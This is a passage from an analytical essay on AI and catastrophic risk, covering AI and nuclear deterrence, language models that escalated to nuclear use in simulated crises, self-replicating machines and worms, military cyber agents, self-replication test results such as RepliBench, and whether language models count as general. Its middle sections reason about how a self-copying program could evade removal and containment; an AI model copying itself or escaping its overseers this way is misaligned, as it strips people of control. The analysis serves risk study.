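Nuclear deterrence requires each side to believe that the other could survive a surprise attack and still strike back. Countries protect this second-strike capability by hiding weapons in submarines or moving them around on trucks. AI could make these weapons easier to find. Software could pick out the faint sound of a submarine in recordings from thousands of underwater microphones, cheap autonomous vessels could follow it, and image-recognition programs could search satellite pictures for missile trucks.

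To disarm a nuclear-armed enemy, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying any given submarine. If the enemy has ten at sea and the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 35% of the time, and a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. To have a 90% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99% chance against each. Large fleets are therefore much safer than small ones. Britain has only submarine-based nuclear weapons and may have just one boat on patrol, so an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying that boat would have a 90% chance of destroying the whole force at sea. Larger fleets would lose some of their advantage if the chances weren't independent, because one breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once.

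Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find in practice. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the ocean blocks radio signals, which is one reason navies want autonomous submarines. This would also make it hard for an underwater drone to report what it had found. Maas and colleagues cite an argument that developers have too few reliable pictures of mobile launchers to train a program to recognise them. An enemy can also build decoys.

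But even a mistaken fear that the enemy can find its submarines may lead a government to build more warheads, give local commanders permission to launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Maas and colleagues add that surveillance drones waiting near another country's nuclear forces might look like preparation for a first strike, even if their owner only wanted to watch. Such fears seem a more realistic danger than a perfect disarming attack, and they also make false alarms more dangerous.

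### False alarms and trust in machines

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rockets.

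Petrov's judgement also makes sense statistically. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is:

0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If better software cuts false alarms to a tenth of that rate, the chance that an alarm is real rises to only about 9%. Officers who have never seen a false alarm may find it hard to believe that most alarms are still false.

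*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it properly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' software had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews had only moments to question the classification.

Automation bias could cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose a new warning system produces a tenth as many false alarms as the old one, but officers pass on 20% of them as genuine instead of 1% because they trust it more. Twice as many false warnings would then reach the leadership. If officers passed on fewer than 10%, the new system would be safer. The result depends on training and procedure as well as on the software. Requiring a separate radar to confirm the attack would help however much officers trusted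 the software.

Another problem with AI for nuclear warning is that engineers have to train and test it on simulations, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. The program that flew in the AlphaDogfight Trials showed that software can depend on features of its training environment that nobody noticed. The worst time to discover such a dependence would be during a crisis, when both sides' forces are moving in unusual ways.

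### Fewer soldiers at risk

Even a weapon that never makes a mistake could make war more likely if it made governments more willing to start one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that soldiers' deaths hurt leaders politically, and that using machines to fight reduces this harm. A strong country could then attack a weak one with less opposition at home. Two strong countries might get into more small clashes, each of which could grow into a larger war.

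For the sake of argument, they assume that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. They argue that the danger still increases as the weapons improve, because better machines replace more soldiers, so better software can't solve the problem. They recommend that armies never send machines into battle without a substantial human presence, and that developers keep large general-purpose models out of weapons, since specialised models are less suited to operating without people.

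They don't measure how much casualties restrain governments, and some evidence suggests that uncrewed weapons make escalation less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a military response and then called it off, saying that killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If Iran had killed a crew, he would have found it harder to call off the response. Uncrewed weapons may therefore lead to more clashes but make each one less likely to escalate. If they doubled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each became a war, the total risk of war would stay about the same.

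Between nuclear powers, fear of nuclear retaliation restrains leaders more than fear of losing pilots does, and autonomous weapons don't remove the threat of retaliation. The argument that sparing pilots makes war more likely is more convincing for wars against weak countries. It applies to nuclear powers mainly when leaders believe that a small clash between machines will stay small.

### Language models in simulated crises

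None of these four mechanisms needs general intelligence. The trading programs of 2010 were extremely narrow, a submarine detector only needs to recognise certain sounds, a warning system classifies signals, and an uncrewed jet can keep a pilot out of danger without understanding the war. But armed forces are also starting to use language models to analyse crises and suggest responses, which requires much broader systems.

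In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how such models behave as leaders of nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The two imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

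On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Neither could see the other's choice for that turn before making its own. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an "accident", in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. The opponent didn't learn that it was an accident.

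At least one side made nuclear signals, such as putting its forces on alert, in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95%. Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level or higher. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

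| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use seem to include models that only threatened to destroy cities, because Payne ranks such a threat above a tactical strike. All-out war occurred three times, but Gemini chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

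Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions and 18% of tactical uses. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. An army could adopt a model that seemed cautious in testing and then get reckless advice from it in a crisis.

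The games can't show how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. Payne had no human players for comparison. His rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. He notes that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain everything. But they could still have made all three models more aggressive.

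A larger test supports this suspicion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 escalation scenarios, each with five possible responses and no territory to win. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of recommendations were for a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, 1.9% of the time. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so two players made about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 46% of games would include it, compared with the 95% that Payne reports. The models and scenarios differ, but the rules of Payne's game probably account for part of the gap.

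Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer each time. A leader who asked such a model for advice might therefore get a different recommendation by asking again. They cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

These results concern advisers with broad knowledge, so they are not direct evidence about narrow weapons. They also don't show machines controlling nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already help shape what human strategists discuss (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will matter most through its influence on how people think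 about escalation and bargaining.

### Reasons to expect deterrence to hold

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers have committed in some form to human control over the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. These commitments probably reflect real interests, since no leader wants a machine to start a war against his wishes. They address automated launch, but not the risk that a leader orders a launch because a program has misled him. Other countries also can't easily check whether the commitments are being kept.

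Deterrence has also survived earlier technologies that experts expected to upset it, including accurate missiles, spy satellites and underwater microphones. Governments adapted by building quieter submarines, moving their missiles and agreeing on hotlines. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly make second strikes impossible. But the record is too short to show that the risk is very low. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year since then, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for those 77 years.

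AI could also make war less likely. Programs that combine data from satellites and radar might recognise reflected sunlight and prevent a false alarm like Petrov's. Programs that can find missile trucks can also count them, which would help countries check whether a rival is keeping to an arms treaty. The same software could therefore reassure or frighten governments, depending on whether its owner wants to verify an agreement or plan an attack.

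Nobody has measured whether the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones. False alarms and shorter decision times look like the most serious dangers, because they require only ordinary software and hurried leaders, whereas a disarming strike would require near-perfect detection. The net effect could be important even if it were too small to notice from year to year. If AI raised the annual chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.2%, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years would rise from about 40% to about 45%.

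## Whether self-replication needs consciousness or general intelligence

Every danger described so far depends on people to build, supply or command the machines. A machine that could copy itself would depend on people much less, because it could replace its own losses. Critch and Krueger think that fast enough replication could make an AI system prepotent, or too powerful for humanity to stop. An obvious objection is that a machine doesn't want to multiply or hurt anyone, and doesn't understand what it is doing.

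### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle gave the strongest version of this objection in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. The review relies on a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Mandarin sits in a closed room and answers written questions in Mandarin by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. People outside think he is fluent. As the blog New Savanna (2017) summarises it, he has only syntax, the rules for handling symbols, and no semantics, or meaning. Searle thinks that computers are in the same position, and that running a program can therefore never be enough to produce understanding or consciousness.

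His argument about danger then goes as follows:

1. A machine could set out to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
2. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
3. A computer isn't conscious merely because it runs a program.
4. Therefore superintelligent computers won't set out to destroy us.

According to Levine in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thinks computers endanger us only as our other tools do, when people misuse them. Searle says it makes no difference whether a computer that flies an aircraft is conscious, and he can easily imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. His objection is harder to dismiss because he can accept almost everything in the earlier sections about drones and dictators, and denies only that the machines could initiate the harm themselves.

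Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, develops this reply by granting, for the sake of argument, that Searle is right about consciousness. Searle admits that a computer might in principle reproduce all the behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer would need internal states that function as desires, even if it felt nothing. Häggström calls these states "z-desires", after the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a person but has no experiences.

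He points out that chess programs already have something similar. A program plays many fast games against versions of itself and adjusts the value it assigns to different positions. It may end up moving both rooks to the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. This plan can beat an opponent even if the program doesn't really want to win. In the same way, a machine could arrive at a harmful plan that its makers never intended. The first step of Searle's argument therefore fails, because a machine needs only something that works like a motive.

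MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes a similar reply from Stuart Russell, who says the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. If its designers tell it to maximise one quantity and leave out something people care about, the best solution may push the omitted thing to an extreme. But MIRI is a research institute concerned with the risks of general AI, and it wasn't arguing that narrow AI is dangerous. It remarked that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world". The replies to Searle therefore show that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, but not how general it has to be.

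Searle's point still matters for blame. We punish people partly because they understood what they were doing, so punishing a program that understands nothing makes little sense. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave a "responsibility gap", because the machine isn't a moral agent and it may be unfair to hold any human responsible for what it did. The gap is smaller when someone knowingly releases a weapon that attacks at random. Threats don't work on such a machine either, so governments would have to deter its owners.

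Consciousness also affects what people may morally do to the machine. Defenders can delete a million copies of a self-copying program without wronging any of them if the program feels nothing. Deleting copies that could suffer might still be justified, but it would be a serious moral decision. If Searle is right, nobody needs to worry about the interests of ordinary computer programs, however intelligent they become.

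### Wiener's warning and the virus

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger of fast but unintelligent machines more than fifty years before Searle's review. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can outdo people at particular tasks without being more intelligent, and that people may work out what such a machine is doing only after it has finished. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall before he can stop it.

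An off switch solves this problem only if people know in time that they should use it. Wiener illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The sorcerer returns just in time and knows the spell to stop it. Without him, the boy might have drowned before finding the spell in his master's library.

Wiener thought this could happen with weapons too. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and to train them on war games. If the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. The machines he described were hardly general. His main example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

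Critch and Krueger quote Wiener's warning alongside their comparison with a virus, which kills its host as a side effect of copying itself. They call getting past the immune system a "domain-specific problem", which is close to a definition of a narrow task.

The comparison with viruses shows that a replicator can destroy something far more intelligent than itself. But it leaves out that viruses have adapted to their hosts over very long periods through mutation and natural selection. Influenza still changes enough that doctors regularly need new vaccines. A computer program normally makes exact copies of itself, so it doesn't improve in this way unless somebody designs it to. A human population also has defences that no single body has, such as quarantine and vaccination. The comparison is therefore better evidence that replication needs no intelligence than that it would overwhelm a whole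 civilisation.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

It may seem impossible for a machine to build something as complicated as itself, because a machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes. Also, if a machine had to contain a complete picture of itself, the picture would have to include a picture of the picture, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s how a machine could avoid this problem. His machine has three working parts and a description, which is a long list of instructions such as a punched tape:

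- The *constructor* reads any description and builds the machine it describes.
- The *copier* duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The *controller* runs the other two in the right order.

If this machine is given a description of a constructor, a copier and a controller, the controller has the constructor build all three, has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The new machine can then do the same. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to copy, so the description does not have to include a description of itself.

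Living cells work in much the same way, reading DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Biologists established this only after von Neumann had worked out the logic. He also saw that his machine could evolve, because if an error in the description changes a part that isn't needed for copying, the offspring will inherit the change.

Self-replication doesn't require consciousness or general intelligence. Von Neumann's constructor is general in one sense, since it can build anything someone describes to it, but it can't write a new description or recognize a bad one.

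Von Neumann proved that a self-replicating machine is logically possible, but he didn't show that anyone can build one. In his first version, the machine floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. He then worked out a fully mathematical version on a grid of squares, where making a part only means changing the state of a square. A computer provides similar conditions for software. It supplies memory and electricity, and a program only has to write the same numbers somewhere else to copy itself.

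### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm showed how quickly software can copy itself. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without anyone having to open a file. Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 computers.

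If it started from one copy and kept up that pace, the time it needed is easy to work out:

log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2 doublings

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes

The other measurements fit reasonably well. Early on, each copy sent itself to about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. If 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds, which implies a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The small difference could mean that more than 75,000 computers were vulnerable, which Moore and colleagues consider likely.

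Doubling can't continue for long. If it had gone on for ten minutes, there would have been nearly two billion trillion copies. One limit was the supply of victims. If *a* is the share of vulnerable computers already infected, and *K* is the rate at which one copy finds vulnerable computers at the start, the share grows at a rate of:

*K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

When *a* is small, the last term is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When *a* reaches 0.9, nine out of ten vulnerable computers already have the worm, so each copy makes new ones at a tenth of its original rate.

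The network also limited how fast the worm could spread. After about three minutes, the copies were together sending 55 million messages a second, or about 730 from each of 75,000 computers. That was less than a fifth of the early rate, because the copies were competing for the same connections. The worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long. It contained nothing designed to destroy data, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and disabled the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also describes two programming mistakes in the code that picked addresses, which left many copies able to search only part of the internet. The worm still spread because different copies searched different parts.

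Human defenders could not have stopped the spread. Even if they had found and cleaned every infected computer within an hour, each copy could have infected about 250 others first, at a rate of one every 14 seconds. To prevent an outbreak, owners would have had to protect about 99.6% of the vulnerable computers beforehand. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but far too few people had installed it.

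Removing the Slammer worm was much easier than stopping it from spreading. Many networks blocked its traffic within an hour. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said it could be removed by restarting the server and then installing the patch or blocking the port it used. The worm couldn't respond to any of these measures. Slammer is therefore strong evidence that a mindless program can spread faster than people can react for ten minutes, but it gives no reason to think that such a program could survive a year of efforts to remove it.

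### Why factories don't copy themselves

A self-copying physical machine would have to do for itself everything that a computer does for a computer worm. It would need energy, metals and plastics, and a way to turn those materials into motors, sensors and chips. The RepRap, a 3D printer that enthusiasts developed in the 2000s, shows how far this is from happening. In 2008 it could print roughly half of its own parts, not counting the screws. People had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine.

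Chips are probably the hardest part for a self-replicating machine to make. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and needs extremely pure chemicals, steady power and thousands of skilled workers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips, and each has about 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers. A robot that could make every part of itself except the chips would stop multiplying when it ran out of chips. Today no machine or group of factories can copy itself from raw materials without people.

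Physical copying would also be much slower. In 1980 a NASA study group designed, on paper, a factory for the Moon that would start at about 100 tonnes and build a copy of itself in a year. If it worked and every copy did the same, the factories would weigh about 100 billion tonnes after 30 years:

100 tonnes × 2³⁰ ≈ 107 billion tonnes

That is roughly as much material as humanity now extracts from the Earth in a year. The growth would eventually be enormous, but after ten years there would be only about 1,000 factories, which people could see, bomb or cut off from power. Critch and Krueger describe the danger of machines that consume the Earth's resources too fast for anyone to intervene. For that to happen, the doubling time would have to be closer to a day than a year.

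Bacteria have no intelligence, but they can build copies of themselves from common chemicals and double in less than an hour. Nobody knows how to build an artificial machine that does the same, and inventing one would be the kind of scientific achievement that people associate with general intelligence, even if the machine itself had none.

### Military cyber agents

Software avoids most of these physical limits. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that this makes it more dangerous than autonomous drones and tanks. If an army loses control of a drone, it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare the result to an industrial accident. An attack program that had copied itself around the world would have no such limit. Defenders would have to find every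 copy and could never be sure they had.

They call such a program, which plans and carries out cyberattacks entirely by itself, a military AI cyber agent (MAICA). They think states will want one because threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful form of pressure, especially for a country that can't afford nuclear weapons. The program could also retaliate with cyberattacks if an enemy killed the country's leaders, much as the Soviet Perimeter system was designed to retaliate with nuclear missiles. If rivals were racing to build these programs, they might deploy them before testing them properly and then lose control of them.

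Dubber and Lazar don't assume superintelligence. They expect a MAICA to combine several specialised programs under another that plans the operation. They admit that nobody is publicly known to have deployed a MAICA. When they wrote in 2025, the planning program was the weakest part because no reliable version existed. They also concede that running a large AI model across many distant computers would be slow.

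They answer three objections:

- *The program would be too fragile.* AI systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy could deceive them. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier for software to deal with than battlefields, because the data already comes in standard, labelled formats. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt.
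- *The program would be too big to hide.* A large AI model takes up a lot of space, so copying it should attract attention. They reply that organisations have repeatedly failed to notice thieves taking hundreds of gigabytes of data, and that many networks are poorly monitored.
- *Governments could ban it.* They reply that a ban would be hard to check, since a country that reveals its cyberweapons makes them useless. Attack software also leaks, as some of the US National Security Agency's did.

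The first reply is convincing about speed and damage but less so about persistence. WannaCry's code contained an accidental off switch, and a researcher triggered it on the day the outbreak began. The $14 billion in damage from both worms was also less than 0.02% of world output in 2017, which was about $80 trillion. A catastrophe would have to do hundreds of times more damage, or kill large numbers of people by shutting off essential services for weeks.

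That is possible, but Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how likely it is or how many people would die. Their definition of a catastrophe, borrowed from the legal scholar Richard Posner, is also broad. Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed around 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. That is far fewer deaths than in a world war.

Power grids can also recover from attacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping manual controls, dividing networks into separate sections and storing important records on paper. Countries that have replaced their manual equipment would find it harder to recover as Ukraine did. A state could also launch such an attack during a war, when engineers couldn't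 travel safely and replacement parts were scarce. The attack would then contribute to a much larger disaster.

### How well AI models replicate in tests

To copy itself, an AI agent would have to get hold of its own model, find computers powerful enough to run it, pay for them or break into them, and keep running when somebody tried to shut it down. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured these skills separately. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 counting only the hardest versions of the tasks.

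The threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of doing that:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The models did well at renting computing power and copying model files past simple security, but badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating on their own at that time but were improving fast. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% for 2023 models to about 60% for the best 2025 models. It still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

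A model that can often complete each step of self-replication may still rarely complete all of them. If it had to complete four steps in a row and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But a copy that could try eight times before anyone stopped it would produce about one new copy on average, enough to keep the population steady. Whether the population grew or shrank would depend on how many attempts defenders allowed.

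These tests also measure what models can do when asked, not whether they would try to replicate without instructions. Models have improved since, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. Breaking in is one of the skills needed for replication, but it is not enough to keep lasting control of the computers.

### Does lasting spread require adaptation?

A program keeps spreading as long as each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it. Defenders can lower that number by repairing the flaw it exploits, blocking its traffic and cleaning infected machines. A program that can't change has no way to raise the number again, so it should eventually die out wherever people are trying to remove it.

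A simple self-replicating program can last for years without adapting, but only on computers that nobody bothers to clean. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later, mostly old machines that their owners had neglected. By then it did very little harm.

Lasting spread against active defenders requires adaptation, but the adaptation doesn't have to come from the program itself. Conficker's developers released several new versions in its first months as security companies blocked the old ones. The worm depended on their general intelligence and had none of its own. A government could maintain an attack program in the same way for years. If opponents arrested or killed the maintainers, however, the program would be left unable to adapt, as Slammer was. Programs could also change at random, with the successful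 versions multiplying, as biological viruses do. But random changes usually break software, and defenders would meanwhile be changing their systems on purpose.

A program with no human help would have to find new weaknesses as fast as defenders repaired the old ones. That might still be a narrow skill, because a system could be better than any person at finding software flaws while knowing nothing about medicine or law. If defenders could respond only with better software, such a system might hold out for a long time.

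But defenders can also cut the power to a data centre, disconnect a country from the internet, trace payments, or replace the infected equipment. To survive all of that, the program would have to do much more than find software flaws. It would have to hide its spending, persuade people to keep machines running and anticipate what governments would do. It may not count as AGI under most definitions, since it could be hopeless at many other tasks, but it would have far broader abilities than a worm or a dogfighting program.

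With today's technology, programs with broad abilities are also easier to contain, because they are large and need special hardware. Slammer fitted into a single message and could run on almost any computer that had the flaw. A capable AI model of 400 gigabytes would take about nine hours to copy at 100 megabits a second, which was fast for a server in 2003, and it could then run only on expensive hardware that most homes and offices don't have. Data centres have much faster connections, but their owners notice when someone else is using their chips. A program small enough to run on almost any computer is likely to be too simple to adapt. Containing adaptable programs will get harder if developers fit the same abilities into much smaller models, as they have repeatedly done so far.

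## Whether language models and robots still count as narrow

Language models are the programs most likely to both copy themselves and adapt, and people often use them as an example of how dangerous narrow AI could be. They reason that a language model must be narrow, however impressive its answers are, because it does only one task, predicting text.

Calling a language model narrow because it predicts text confuses how developers train it with what it can do afterwards. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of words. The text includes proofs, contracts and computer code, which the model predicts better if it learns some mathematics, law and programming. Developers then reward it for solving problems, especially ones where software can check the answer, so predicting text is no longer its only training task. Unlike the dogfighting program, which learned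 one skill, a trained language model can draft a will, find a bug and explain a poem.

These models are clearly broad, but general intelligence also requires competence at most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and it is harder to say whether they have it.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to find out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of them.

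In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard "harness" and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. With those features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness.

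The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that Sol did badly largely because the standard harness discarded its reasoning.

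The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because any developer can turn on the memory features and anyone using Astra to plan an attack would do so.

With those features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. This is much better evidence of generality than a high exam score, because a model can't have memorised the rules of a game it has never seen. But unlike wars and businesses, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize said both before and after the result that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

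### Long tasks and judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by their 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. METR measures it on more than a hundred software tasks. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

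Those doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent progress, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

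A bigger limitation is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks and some that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

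Results from real workplaces are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates for coding agents working alone on the company's own research:

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

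These success rates rose quickly, but they are low for systems that some people call generally intelligent, even though programming is what the models are best at. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Who says AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the launch of Astra as the start of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived." Both men have a commercial interest in these claims. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

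Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that specialists in Australia also disagreed with OpenAI. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

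Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, takes a middle position. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. He asked it to find and answer an open question in his field. It chose to study company registration fees, found the data and estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project and thought the result was close to a real contribution. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never removed anything.

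Morris and colleagues proposed a scale on which a "competent" general system must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The best models of late 2026 meet that standard on many short tasks with clear answers but often fail on long ones that need judgement, so their rating depends on which tasks count. Whether or not they are AGI, they are far too broad to be narrow AI.

Language models are therefore a poor illustration of the claim that narrow AI can pose transformational risk. Any harm they cause shows that AI can be dangerous before people agree that it is general, which is a weaker claim. That harm supports the stronger claim only if a much narrower program could also have caused it.

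### Arguing with experts

Persuasion is a good test of this, because Ngo argued that manipulation could be a narrow skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

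| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | The AI's lead over them |
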